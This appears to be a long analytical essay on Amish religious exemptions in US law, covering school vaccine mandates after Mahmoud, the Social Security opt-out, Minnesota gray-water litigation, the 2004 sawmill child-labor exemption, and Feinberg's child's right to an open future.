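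The judges first considered whether the repeal was neutral toward religion. The plaintiffs quoted hostile remarks by several legislators, including sponsors of the repeal, which had passed by 84 to 61 in one house and 36 to 26 in the other. The judges replied that a few members do not speak for a whole legislature, and that the debate had been long and mostly respectful. They also held that taking away a religious exemption is not in itself an attack on religion. This seems right, because otherwise no state could ever withdraw a religious exemption, and legislators would have good reason never to grant one.

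General applicability was a harder question, because New York still excuses children for medical reasons. KBEW 98 Country's *Parents can opt their children out of LGBTQ-friendly storybooks* quotes the Amish plaintiffs' first petition, in which their lawyers complained that New York may excuse a child if a vaccine would damage the child's lungs but not if it would damage the child's soul. The judges answered that excusing a child whom a vaccine would injure serves the state's purpose of protecting health, while excusing a healthy child only adds to the risk. The medical exemption also covers a specific vaccine and must be renewed each year, while the religious one covered every vaccine for as long as the child was in school.

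The result depends a good deal on how broadly a court describes the state's purpose, as the legal scholar Zalman Rothschild points out in *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal* (2026). A medical exemption serves "public health", but if the purpose is to stop measles, a child unvaccinated for medical reasons can spread the disease as easily as one unvaccinated for religious reasons. Judges can therefore reach either result by choosing the description. The broad description is more natural for this law, though, because a vaccination program meant to protect children should not knowingly injure them.

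### Whether isolation limits contagion

The plaintiffs also argued that the Amish are a tiny group living in remote places, so the danger they pose "pales in comparison" with that from all the medically exempt children in the state. If that was true, New York was punishing a religious practice that posed less risk than the secular exemption it allowed.

The judges gave two answers. First, they compared the exemptions as wholes, as the Supreme Court had in Tandon, rather than comparing one religious community with one secular group. Second, they considered where the unvaccinated children were. A child with a medical exemption usually sits among vaccinated classmates, who are unlikely to catch a disease or pass it on. By the plaintiffs' own account, nearly every child in an Amish school is unvaccinated, so an infection can spread to almost all of them. Such clusters had driven the outbreak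 that led to the repeal. The court record also contained examples of measles, whooping cough, tetanus or polio in Amish communities in New York and elsewhere. The judges concluded that isolation "does not protect their communities from disease".

That is good evidence of danger to Amish children but weaker evidence of danger to anyone else. The three schools take only local Amish pupils, so the classmates most at risk mostly have parents who also declined vaccination. Tetanus does not pass from person to person. Unvaccinated children whose parents obey the law by teaching them at home can still meet at church.

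Even so, the Amish hire drivers, sell to their neighbors and work alongside outsiders on building sites, and infection can spread in both directions through these contacts. Isolation probably lowers the risk to other people but doesn't remove it. A mistake could do serious harm. Rothschild cites figures showing that of 649 measles patients in New York City's part of the 2018–19 outbreak, 49 were hospitalized and 20 of those needed intensive care.

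New York also has an argument that does not depend on protecting outsiders. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had let her nine-year-old niece and ward offer religious magazines on the street in breach of a child-labor law. The Court reasoned that adults may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. It added that parents have no more right to refuse a required vaccine for a child on religious grounds than for themselves, and that religious liberty gives nobody a right to expose the child or other people to disease. The remark on vaccination was an aside, since the case was about child labor. But the justices kept treating vaccination as the standard example of a limit on religious freedom, and in *Yoder* Burger distinguished *Prince* by noting that nobody had shown any harm to the Amish children's health.

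### How heavy a burden is, and what kind

The judges found the law neutral and generally applicable, but they still had to decide whether it burdened the parents as Wisconsin had burdened Jonas Yoder. The plaintiffs argued that it burdened them more than the storybooks had burdened the parents in Mahmoud, because a parent can respond to a lesson at home but cannot undo an injection.

The Second Circuit replied that this "measures the wrong thing". Under Mahmoud, a court must ask what kind of burden a law imposes, and even a very heavy burden can be of the wrong kind. The judges gave the example of a large fine, which may hurt a person more than a short jail term but is still not imprisonment. They reasoned that in Yoder and Mahmoud the state had used schooling to press children toward views at odds with their parents' faith. New York's vaccination law does not affect what the Amish teach,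 and it does not require children to affirm anything or sit through lessons chosen by the state.

They had support from another appeals court. In *Perry v. Marteney*, decided in April 2026, the Fourth Circuit vacated a lower court's order requiring a religious exemption from a West Virginia law that, like New York's, allowed medical but not religious exemptions. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that the law was a public health measure and "not an instrument of ideological indoctrination". He added that neither *Yoder* nor *Mahmoud* had involved a need for some people to act to protect everyone.

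The Second Circuit's distinction fits Mahmoud's wording, but it fits Yoder less well than the judges suggested. Part of Burger's objection to high school was that it took Amish teenagers away from their community. A New York family that obeys the law by teaching at home also takes its children out of an Amish group, where the parents say much of their religious upbringing happens. The judges called the requirement a health condition on attending school, but in the parents' view they cannot meet it without sinning.

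The Supreme Court's own practice also poses a problem for the Second Circuit. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), an emergency ruling, the justices restored an order against California policies under which schools did not tell parents that their child was changing gender at school unless the child consented. They criticized the appeals court in that case for reading *Mahmoud* too narrowly. They also compared the two cases by degree, writing that the intrusion on the parents was "greater than" the one in *Mahmoud*. The Second Circuit did not discuss that comparison. It treated *Mirabelli* as a case about school officials who displaced parents by hiding something central to their child's upbringing. On that view, the burdens in *Mirabelli* and *Mahmoud* may be the same in kind and differ only in degree. *Mirabelli* shows that *Mahmoud* extends beyond lessons, but not that it extends to medicine.

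Courts have to draw a line somewhere if Smith is to have any effect on families. Rothschild observes that it is hard to teach children the religious value of refusing vaccines while having them vaccinated. That is true, and the same goes for any law that makes a child do what the parents' religion forbids, whether it concerns blood transfusions, working hours or car seats. If all such laws interfere with religious development in Yoder's sense, parents can demand strict scrutiny of almost any rule about their children, and Smith's general rule applies mainly to adults without children. Alito wrote Mahmoud as an exception to Smith. The Second Circuit's reading is probably the better one because it keeps Mahmoud an exception, even if the judges gave too little attention to what the Amish lose when their schools close.

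### What the December 2025 order meant

Rothschild, writing before the June ruling, thought the Supreme Court's order suggested the opposite outcome. He says the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate that lacked religious exemptions. He does not welcome the step, but argues by elimination that it had only one sensible meaning.

The Amish filed their petition after Mahmoud came out, so the Court was not following its common practice of holding a petition while it decides a related case and then returning it to the lower court. The Court has said it issues such an order when there is a reasonable probability that the lower court would reject one of its own premises on reconsideration. The Second Circuit had already explained, in March 2025, that Yoder was about education and vaccination was about public health. If the justices had found that explanation sufficient,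 they would not have needed to ask for another. Rothschild concludes that they must have thought Mahmoud applied to vaccines. Judge Paul Niemeyer, dissenting in Perry, went further and treated the order as a binding instruction to lower courts.

A more modest explanation is that the justices vacated the judgment only to remove one bad reason. In March 2025 the Second Circuit had also reasoned that vaccination, unlike compulsory high school, did not threaten the survival of the Amish as a community. Mahmoud made that reason unusable because it sided with Catholic parents in Maryland, whose community's survival was not in doubt. In June 2026 the Second Circuit left that reason out and relied only on the kind of burden. Rothschild considered this explanation and rejected it because he thought vacating a whole judgment was a clumsy way to remove one bad reason when the judgment also had a good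 one. He may be expecting too much consistency from an order without an opinion. Some justices may have wanted to extend Mahmoud to vaccines, while others only wanted to see how the lower court would apply it.

He allowed that the Second Circuit could decline to act on the hint and keep following the Supreme Court's long record of statements about vaccination until the justices openly retracted them, which is more or less what it did.

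If Rothschild is right about where the Court is heading, states would have difficulty refusing religious exemptions. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that it cannot achieve its aim while granting the exemption, and the Court has treated other states' ability to do so as evidence against such claims. In their first petition, the Amish plaintiffs said that 46 other states allowed religious exemptions from school vaccination, according to The Washington Times (2025). New York had allowed one for more than fifty years. The state could answer that the outbreak showed the harm that policy caused, but the justices have seldom accepted such answers in recent religion cases.

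The Court's later orders support the modest explanation. On September 8, 2026, the justices refused to let a Catholic mother in New York send her son to kindergarten unvaccinated while her case continued (Mark, 2026, *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y.*). The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) gives no reasons and notes that Alito and Justice Neil Gorsuch would have granted her request.

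On December 3, 2026, the Supreme Court also turned down a parent from Maine, which had repealed its religious exemption from school vaccine requirements in 2019. James Childs had been unable to enroll his son in eighth grade and was paying for remote lessons. He objected to vaccines because he linked them to abortion, and argued that Maine could not refuse him an exemption while excusing other children on medical grounds. Maine replied that falling vaccination rates would bring measles back, and noted that the country had lost its measles-elimination status the day before he filed. Again, only Alito and Gorsuch noted that they disagreed with the Court's decision. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) called it a notable break from the Court's recent rulings expanding religious rights.

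Neither refusal decides the underlying question, because the Court can deny emergency relief for reasons unrelated to the merits. When it declined to block a vaccine rule for Maine's health workers in 2021, Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh said they were wary of settling such matters on short notice and without full argument. Still, if a majority believed that parents have a presumptive right to refuse vaccines, it passed up two chances in three months to put a child back in school.

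The Amish plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court a second time to hear their case. On December 4, 2026, Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026), citing USA Today, reported that the justices would decide in the coming weeks whether to take it. A full hearing requires four votes, while emergency relief requires five. The plaintiffs want an exemption for themselves and are not asking the Court to strike down New York's law, according to Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026). But a victory would be hard to limit to them, because after Mahmoud, courts can no longer reserve Yoder for the Amish. Any parent with a sincere religious objection to vaccines could make the same claim, including parents whose children attend crowded city schools.

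## Exemptions written into statute and the conditions attached to them

Some of the most valuable Amish exemptions came from Congress rather than the courts. Legislators are freer than judges to set terms because they can specify in advance who qualifies and what they must give up, while a judge who exempts one believer has to be ready for similar claims from others.

### Opting out of Social Security

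The Amish believe that a church must look after its own elderly and needy members, and they consider it wrong to pay into Social Security or to draw benefits from it. Section 1402(g) of the US tax code lets self-employed people with such beliefs apply for an exemption. The matching rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Members of certain religious groups opposed to insurance* (2013), sets these conditions:

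1. The applicant belongs to a recognized religious sect and, because of its established teachings, conscientiously opposes insurance that pays for death, disability, old age, retirement or medical care.
2. The sect has for a substantial period supported its dependent members at a level that is reasonable given how its members live.
3. The sect has existed continuously since December 31, 1950.
4. The applicant waives all Social Security benefits and Medicare hospital coverage, and has not already become entitled to any.

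The first condition covers private insurance too, so someone who dislikes federal programs but carries life insurance does not qualify. The second excludes even sincere objectors if their faith does not provide for its dependent members. For that reason, the Tax Court in 1976 turned down a follower of Sai Baba, an Indian religious teacher, who opposed insurance on religious grounds.

The cut-off date is probably tied to the start of the tax. Congress extended Social Security to the self-employed in 1950, so nobody can have founded a qualifying sect to escape it. But the date gets harder to defend as time passes. A church founded in 1951 could have looked after its members for 75 years and would still fail the test. A new religion could eventually meet even the demand for a long history that Burger made in *Yoder*.

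Self-employed people pay a combined Social Security and Medicare rate of 15.3 percent, according to Church Law & Tax's *Church & Clergy Tax Guide*. The exemption therefore saves an Amish carpenter who clears $40,000 a year about $5,650 (somewhat less in practice, because half of the tax is deductible from taxable income). In exchange, he gives up a pension, disability payments and hospital coverage in old age, and depends on his church instead.

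If a member leaves the church, or if the church stops supporting its dependents, the exemption and the waiver end. He then pays the tax and can earn benefits, but gets no credit for the exempt years.

### An Amish employer loses, and Congress responds

Section 1402(g) covered only the self-employed. From 1970 to 1977, an Amish farmer and carpenter named Lee employed several other Amish people and did not withhold their Social Security taxes or pay the employer's share. The Internal Revenue Service billed him for more than $27,000. He paid $91, the amount due for the first quarter of 1973, and sued for a refund. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled for him, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *United States v. Lee* (1982).

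Burger, who had written *Yoder* ten years earlier, also wrote this opinion. He accepted that the tax made Lee act against his religion. But he thought that Social Security needed compulsory contributions to stay solvent and could not accommodate "myriad exceptions" for every kind of belief. He also saw no principled way to separate this tax from the income tax, so if Lee could refuse to pay, a pacifist could refuse to pay the share of the income tax that went to war.

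Burger also gave weight to Lee's decision to become an employer. When believers enter business "as a matter of choice", he wrote, they may not impose their religious limits on the laws that bind others in that business. He added that exempting an employer would impose the employer's faith on his workers. That objection is serious when a Catholic or atheist worker would lose coverage because of his employer's beliefs, but it was weak in this case because Lee's workers were Amish. Going into business also became less of a free choice in later decades, as farmland grew scarce.

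Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that Lee should lose but thought Burger had given the wrong reasons. He wrote that extending the exemption to Amish employers would be simple and would probably help Social Security's finances, because the benefits the Amish gave up would more than offset the lost taxes, though he gave no figures. He also found Burger's distinction from *Yoder* unconvincing, since Wisconsin's interest in schooling was surely as strong as the federal interest in collecting these taxes. He ruled against Lee because judges would otherwise have to decide which religions deserved a tax exemption.

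Burger had left room for Congress to create an exemption, and in 1988 it did. Section 3127 of the Internal Revenue Code exempts employers and their employees from Social Security taxes when both belong to sects that meet the conditions of section 1402(g). If the employer is a partnership, every partner must belong to one. This addresses Burger's concern about imposing an employer's faith on employees, because an Amish carpenter who hires a Catholic still owes the tax on the Catholic's wages. It also gives the Amish a financial reason to work for one another, since an Amish man who takes a job in an outsider's factory pays toward benefits that his church tells him not to collect.

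### Giving up the matching benefit

Stevens explained in a footnote that Lee's claim differed from the pacifist's because the Amish give up benefits from the fund and support the people it would otherwise have supported. Most people who object to a tax cannot offer the government anything equivalent.

Exemptions seem easiest to get when a group gives up the benefit that goes with a duty and pays its own costs. The school exemption roughly fits this pattern, since Amish teenagers stop using public schools and their families go on paying school taxes.

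The trade also answers a common complaint, described in Swan's *How Should We Treat Religion?*, that religious exemptions subsidize believers. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher and one of the critics Swan discusses, sees no good reason to excuse people from laws that serve the general welfare because of beliefs they hold on faith. It is hard to call the Amish carpenter subsidized when he has given up his pension. But the trade does nothing for secular objectors, to whom Swan would give the same legal protection as believers. Section 1402(g) would still exclude a secular commune that had its own old-age fund and gave up exactly what an Amish church gives up.

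In practice, the trade also works only for benefits that one person can decline without affecting anyone else's, such as a pension. A person can't give up clean groundwater this way because the neighbors drink it too.

### Wastewater in Fillmore County

The Swartzentruber Amish of Fillmore County, Minnesota, used to pipe their gray water (from dishes, laundry and baths, but not toilets) straight onto the ground. In 2013 the county began requiring a septic system for it. The county made some allowance for the Amish by setting a standard tank size of 1,000 gallons for their homes. But their church forbids septic systems, and they wrote to ask "in the name of our Lord" for an exemption. State officials instead began enforcement proceedings against 23 families. Four Amish men sued in 2017, and the county responded by asking a judge to remove families from their homes if they did not install the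 systems within six months.

The men relied on the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act, which Congress passed after *Boerne* to restore strict scrutiny for some state and local rules, including those on land use. Under the act, judges decide whether officials had a compelling reason and used the least restrictive means available, whereas section 1402(g) specifies who qualifies for an exemption and what they must give up in return.

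As a less restrictive means, the families proposed a mulch basin, a large pit of wood chips that catches the solids while the water drains into the soil below. Montana and Wyoming allow them. The families built theirs in 2017, so they were also offering to treat their own waste.

A Minnesota appeals court ruled that mulch basins would not adequately protect health and the environment, as Religion Clause's *Minnesota Amish Must Install Septic Tanks* (2020) reports. In *Mast v. Fillmore County* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the state court to reconsider. Justice Gorsuch, writing only for himself, thought the lower courts had wrongly made the families prove that the basins would work, when the county had to prove that they would not work "on these particular farms with these particular claimants". He also noted that Minnesota lets campers, hunters and cabin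 owners pour gray water on the ground if they carry it by hand.

The families won in the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *Mast v. County of Fillmore* (2023), though the judges did not decide whether mulch basins were good enough. They ruled that officials had not shown a compelling reason to regulate these four households, because the evidence was largely guesswork. Nobody had tested the families' water. The figure of 100 gallons a day per household came from a county employee's estimate of how many five-gallon buckets the Amish carried, although their houses had running water. Officials had also objected that the basins needed three feet of dry soil beneath them, which would be hard to find. In a footnote, the judges doubted this objection because officials routinely approved Amish outhouses that needed the same three feet.

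The ruling places a heavy burden on the county. Amish dishwater probably carries much the same bacteria as any other dishwater, and Fillmore County sits on cracked limestone that lets wastewater reach the groundwater quickly. County staff had also seen the basins backed up with sludge. Still, officials had years to take samples, and they passed up a chance to add evidence after the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back. The judges left them free to try again with better proof. Until they do, any remaining risk falls on people who drink from nearby wells, who have not given up or agreed to anything.

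### Teenagers in sawmills

The neighbors are at least adults who can complain to the county. The trade is least appropriate when the risk falls on a child inside the group, as it does under the exemption Congress added to the child-labor laws in 2004.

This exemption grew partly out of the earlier one for schools. Training a 14-year-old on a family farm was usually legal, because federal child-labor law largely exempts family farms. But more and more Amish families were opening sawmills and furniture shops, and the law barred anyone under 16 from manufacturing jobs and anyone under 18 from working in a sawmill building. Labor Department inspectors began fining the owners, sometimes as much as $20,000.

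The House Committee on Education and the Workforce's *H.R. 1943, Legislation Amending the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2004) records the arguments made at a hearing in October 2003. Representative Joseph Pitts of Pennsylvania, the bill's sponsor, said inspectors had fined an Amish leatherworker because his 15-year-old daughter was running the cash register in a shop with machines at the back. Pitts put the fine at $10,000 in his statement and at $8,000 under questioning. Christ Blank, who chaired a national committee of Old Order Amish, quoted Erickson's testimony from *Yoder*. He also said that an owner had sent a boy home on an inspector's orders, and that the boy came back in tears to ask when he could work again.

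Nicholas Clark, a lawyer for the United Food and Commercial Workers union, opposed the bill. He said that the death rate in sawmilling and woodworking was five times the national average, and that seven workers under 18 had died in those jobs between 1988 and 1997, including a 17-year-old Amish boy who was electrocuted. His main objection was that the bill would disadvantage the people it was supposed to help, because "only Amish children lose" the protection that the law gives all other children.

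Pitts and his allies replied that other people's children face similar dangers. Pitts's own son had used a bandsaw in shop class at 14, and Blank mentioned a local boy who had just broken his neck playing football. These comparisons show that Americans are inconsistent about danger to teenagers, but they don't show that sawmills are safe. However, Clark counted deaths without knowing how many teenagers worked in sawmills, so nobody could calculate the risk of stacking boards at a distance from the saw.

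Congress passed the exemption in January 2004. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #55* (2010) explains the terms. It covers teenagers aged 14 to 17 whom a statute or court order excuses from school after the eighth grade. They may work in a shop that processes wood but may not operate power-driven woodworking machines or help anyone else do so. They must have protection from flying debris, noise and sawdust, and "close, direct, constant, and uninterrupted" supervision by an adult relative or an adult member of their sect. An adult here is anyone 18 or older, so a boy's older brother could qualify.

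The ban on operating machines deals with the most obvious danger, but it would not have helped another worker on Clark's list, a 16-year-old who died by electrocution while doing odd jobs and cleaning up, the kind of work the exemption allows. The ban also depends on teenagers obeying it. William Burkholder, an Amish sawmill owner who testified for the bill, said that a child at his business had cut himself running a saw without permission.

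Under this exemption, the owner gets a worker, the parents get to train their child among Amish people, and the church is more likely to keep the child as a member. Representative Mark Souder of Indiana, who supported the bill, guessed that half to three-quarters of those who had to find work outside the community would leave the faith. The teenager gets a trade and the company of relatives, but also takes on all of the physical danger. One 16-year-old on Clark's list lost his foot to a conveyor belt. An Amish church may well pay the hospital bill in such a case, but the boy still has to live with the injury.

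Even the Social Security exemption affects children to some extent, because Social Security pays benefits to the families of workers who die. A father who opts out leaves his children dependent on the church if he is killed. But he signs the waiver himself, as an adult, and his children can join the system when they start work if they do not join the church. The woodworking exemption gives a teenager no comparable way to undo the decision. Parents may accept some risks for a child if the law regards them as trustees of the child's interests, though these parents also have their own reasons for wanting the child in the shop. The Labor Department does not require the teenager's agreement. Blank's tearful boy would no doubt have given it, but his eagerness to get back to work is weak evidence that he understood the danger.

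## The child's right to an open future

A fourteen-year-old may be delighted to leave school for a job in his uncle's sawmill, but the man he will be at 25 has the most reason to complain. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, gave the best-known account of how parents could wrong that man while he is still a boy. His 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" uses *Yoder* as one of its main examples.

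### Rights held in trust

Feinberg sorted moral rights by who can hold them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only adults hold autonomy rights, which protect a person's decisions about matters such as religion, because using them takes judgment that young children lack. Children also have rights of their own. Some come from their dependence on adults for food, shelter and care, and Feinberg called the others rights-in-trust.

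A right-in-trust is an adult's autonomy right that other people must save for a child until he is old enough to use it. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) quotes Feinberg's illustration. A two-month-old can't walk, so nobody can stop him from walking down the sidewalk today. But anyone who cut off his legs would violate his right to walk there "in advance", years before he could have used it. Each autonomy right of an adult has a matching right-in-trust, and Feinberg calls the whole set the right to an open future.

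Protecting the future adult can mean overruling the child. Feinberg wrote that respecting a child's later autonomy "often requires preventing his free choice now". Murdoch (2014) takes this line as central to his view in *Re-defining an Open Future*. So the boy's eagerness to start at the sawmill doesn't settle whether his parents may let him.

Feinberg based the right on self-determination, meaning a person's authority over his own life, and self-fulfilment, which he understood largely as developing one's own talents and inclinations. Both seem circular, because a person can't shape himself before he has a self, and what would fulfil him depends partly on which interests his parents chose to encourage. Feinberg answered that the self forms gradually. A baby arrives with some inherited tendencies, and at each later stage the half-formed self contributes a little more to its own development.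 Parents can therefore respect the self that is already forming, even though they also shape it.

Feinberg concluded from this that schooling should send a child into the adult world "with as many open opportunities as possible", equipped to choose whichever life suits his abilities and mature character. Ideally, the state would let the widest and most random mix of influences act on him without steering him toward any of them. Murdoch replies that she would not give racist ideas equal exposure, and would expose a child to them only enough to strengthen his resistance. Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values by teaching and example, but he objected to their leaving a child unable to live in any other way.

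### What Feinberg thought of the ruling

The Amish exemption seems to violate the child's right to an open future. In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) quotes Feinberg's warning about "an education that renders a child fit for only one way of life". Such a child may become a pious farmer but will find it hard to become an engineer, a doctor or a lawyer.

Feinberg also objected to Burger's worry that by requiring two more years of school, Wisconsin would largely decide the children's religious future. He thought Burger misunderstood the purpose of state intervention, which is to let the child decide later. In his view, Burger showed sensitivity to the parents' interests but very little to the child's interest in choosing an occupation.

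Yet Feinberg declined to call the decision mistaken, apparently because of the difference between eight and ten years of schooling. He wrote that White and the justices who joined him sided with the parents only because that difference was minor for the child's interests and might be crucial to the survival of the Amish. Bandman takes this as Feinberg's own opinion and finds it baffling in someone who wanted to maximize children's opportunities. Murdoch reads Feinberg as rejecting Burger's argument and leaving the verdict open. Murdoch's reading is safer, since Feinberg's sentence describes what the justices thought.

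Either way, the position is less inconsistent than Bandman suggests. Feinberg could think that an Amish upbringing narrows a child's prospects too much and also that Wisconsin's law would have done little to widen them. A girl who grew up in an Amish home, spent two years in a public high school and left on her sixteenth birthday would still have had no diploma.

Bandman has a good reply, though. He asks how many children who stop after eighth grade ever return for the eleventh and twelfth grades, which colleges normally require. He gives no figure, but his point doesn't depend much on one. The ninth and tenth grades matter mostly because they lead to the next two, so it is misleading to treat them as a dispensable fifth of a ten-year education.

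### The case against the exemption in five premises

Critics who use Feinberg's idea against the exemption need something like this argument:

1. Adults have a right to choose their own work, religion and way of life.
2. Children therefore have a claim, now, that nobody close off those choices before they can make them.
3. Ending school after the eighth grade closes off an important part of those choices.
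4. The interests of the parents and their church are not strong enough to justify this.
5. The state can keep the choices open without favoring one way of life over another.

If all five are true, Wisconsin was right to prosecute.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, but it implies less than it appears to. Millum compares the right it asserts with the right to own property, which a person can have while owning nothing. Similarly, an adult's right to choose her work means that others may not bar her from medicine, but it does not follow that anyone had to prepare her for medical school.

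Millum mainly attacks the second premise. He thinks the example of the infant's legs is misleading. Cutting them off violates the right to bodily integrity, which the baby already has, and would be just as wrong if doctors knew he would never walk. It also destroys a capacity, while the dispute about schooling concerns options. Bandman's comparison of Amish pupils to a fourteen-year-old whose father refused him surgery for a cleft palate has the same problem. People object to the father's refusal because of what it did to the boy's body and health.

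Feinberg also hints at a more formal argument that because it will be wrong to make certain choices for a child once she is an adult, it is wrong to make them for her now. Millum replies that respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides at the time. For example, if Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen next week, she has permission, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child is not yet autonomous, so there is no autonomous decision to respect.

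The pen example doesn't prove as much as Millum needs. People can violate someone's right by an act done long before its effects arrive. A builder who knowingly puts a rotten staircase into a school wrongs the pupil who falls through it twenty years later, even if she wasn't born when he built it. The gap in Feinberg's argument is in what the right covers. The pupil has a right not to be injured, but an adult has no general right to have been taught chemistry. The second premise therefore has to be supported by something other than adult liberty.

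In his first article, Millum allows that children plausibly have a claim to a valuable range of options, but says that someone would first have to work out which options people are owed. Millum (2025) goes further in *No right to an open future* and finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right of this kind, whether it forbids parents to close options or requires them to provide some. He argues that where claims made in its name are justified, they rest on the child's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes, so he doesn't conclude that parents may do as they like.

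Applying this to the Amish would turn a dispute about openness into one about harm. A critic would have to show that leaving school at 14 makes children poorer, more dependent or less able to live well. That is a better dispute to have, because evidence can help resolve it. But it also gives the parents a reply, since they believe an Amish life is in their daughter's interest.

### Many options, enough options, or the capacity to choose

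The second premise also doesn't specify how many options adults must keep open. Millum distinguishes three readings of Feinberg. On the strongest, a child has a right to as many options as possible. On the moderate reading, the child has a right to a reasonable range of options, and on the weakest, only to grow into someone capable of choosing.

Feinberg's wording often supports the maximal version of the right, and so does his method. If a child's rights mirror an adult's, every choice an adult is free to make should be held in trust for the child, and Feinberg gives no rule for excluding any. It would be absurd to read this as a duty to provide the means for every choice. Adults are free to publish newspapers and broadcast their opinions, and no parent or government could give every eighteen-year-old the means to do both.

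Even if the right to an open future only forbids parents from closing off options, it is still too demanding. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptized as infants. Its leader offers to baptize Graeme's baby daughter at home, free of charge, and Graeme declines, which permanently closes off her option to join. In another of Millum's cases, Shamina takes a better job in a new city, where her musical son's school will be adequate but will offer no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. It is hard to believe that either parent has violated their child's rights.

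In *The Child's Right to an Open Future?*, Mills (2003) questions whether keeping a child's future open is possible, or even desirable. Time, as well as money, limits a child's options. A girl who practices the violin for four hours a day can't spend those hours on gymnastics. If her parents instead give her a month of each, she may nominally keep both options but lose any real chance of excelling at either. Growing up in one tradition also gives a child things that brief exposure to many can't. Every upbringing closes some futures, so closing some is not in itself an objection to an Amish upbringing.

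Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, keeps the right but asks less of parents. She argues that they have a duty to help provide a range of "feasible and valuable options" in the child's circumstances, and a duty to develop the child's ability to seek information, reflect critically and reach independent conclusions. A mother who has her child drop gymnastics for the violin can satisfy both. Lotz's version also explains why atheist parents should let a curious child attend a church meeting, though Millum thinks respect for the child's current wishes would explain this equally well.

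Lotz's answer to Mills succeeds, because it is possible to provide a reasonable range of options. But the standard now depends mostly on which options count as "valuable". An Amish father could reply that his daughter will be able to farm, teach school, keep a shop or raise a family, and that these are the valuable options.

A claim only to the capacity to choose avoids that dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes an open future roughly as one in which children become adults capable of choosing. Millum suspects that most philosophers accept such a claim and that it therefore settles few controversies. The claim still has substance, since Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro based a long critique of *Yoder* on children's claim to an education in critical reflection. But children are owed more than the capacity to choose, because a man who can reason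 well about whether to become a nurse may still be unable to read the application form.

The most plausible reading is that the child has a right to enough options and the capacity to choose among them. This reading makes the third and fifth premises much harder to establish, because someone has to say which options count.

### Two sets of options that do not overlap much

The table compares two possible upbringings for the same girl. In the first, Amish parents raise her and she leaves school at 14. In the second, she grows up in a suburb and finishes high school. A life is marked as open if someone with that upbringing could realistically be living it at 30.

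| Life at 30 | Amish upbringing | Suburban upbringing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baptized member on an Amish farm | Open | Closed |
| Teacher in an Amish school | Open | Closed |
| Shopkeeper in an Amish district | Open | Closed |
| Carpenter on an ordinary building crew | Open | Open |
| Nurse | Closed | Open |
| Engineer | Closed | Open |
| Lawyer | Closed | Open |
| Accountant | Closed | Open |

The entries are simplified, since outsiders occasionally join the Amish and a determined person can return to her studies at 20. But both routes are hard, and a critic who counts one as open should count the other as open too.

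The suburban list leaves out three lives that the Amish upbringing offers, so comparing the two requires some way of weighing what the girl gains against what she loses. If the suburban list contained everything on the Amish list and more, people with very different values could agree that it was at least as good without ranking one life against another.

Counting the lives open to the girl isn't a neutral method, because the score depends on how finely someone divides those lives, even when her prospects stay the same. On the first count, the suburb wins by five to four. But an Amish farmer under a strict Ordnung, with no indoor plumbing, lives very differently from one whose church allows tractors. If those count as two lives, the score is five to five. If civil and electrical engineering also count as two, the suburb is ahead again.

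By most ordinary ways of counting options, the wider society surely offers more than an Amish district, probably far more. That doesn't show that the child is better off with the larger set. Someone who thinks that most of the value in life lies in faith, family and close neighbors will see the four suburban careers as nearly the same and the loss of the Amish lives as enormous, while someone who cares most about finding work that suits her talents will see the careers as very different and the loss as small.

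One reason to prefer the larger set, whatever it contains, is the belief that a life is better when a person has chosen it from a wide range. Philosophers call a policy perfectionist when it rests on an ideal of the good life like this one. A perfectionist case against the exemption may be right, but it gives up the fifth premise, because the state would be favoring a way of life in which people choose for themselves over one in which they accept what their church hands down. A government that wants to stay neutral between the two has to leave religious parents a good deal of room.

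The table leaves out a third upbringing, in which the girl has an Amish home and church and also goes to high school. If this upbringing kept every option in the table open, it would be better than the other two, and there would be no need to weigh them against each other. So the puzzle about counting arises only if Hostetler's prediction that high school would eventually destroy the Amish community was at least partly right.

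The prediction also matters because nobody can be Amish alone. If enough teenagers left the community after high school, the options in the first three rows would disappear for everyone born later. The community therefore has a real interest in keeping its young people. But it is peculiar to weigh that interest against one girl's claim, because she would get less schooling so that other people's children could have more options.

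### Amish parents also want their children to agree

Feinberg presents an open future as the alternative to teaching a child one view of how to live. Kyla Ebels-Duggan, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks the contrast is false. She points out in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing* that Amish parents also want their children to live by values the children themselves endorse. The parents will have failed unless their children eventually follow Amish values of their own accord. The Amish practice adult baptism, so their children must choose for themselves whether to join the church.

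She argues that Feinberg must mean that other lives should remain "live" for the child, so that he can take them seriously as possibilities for himself. But good parents rule out some possibilities on purpose. They try to raise a child who could not seriously consider treating other people as worthless, and nobody thinks that this wrongs him. Parents therefore have to decide which outlooks should stay live, and they can do so only by using their own convictions about what is valuable. Amish parents make the same kind of decision but rule out different outlooks.

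In her view, the real objection to them is that they teach something false. A critic may admire farming in the service of God and still reject the lesson that it is the only good way to live. This is a disagreement about values, so the state cannot claim merely to be protecting autonomy when it intervenes.

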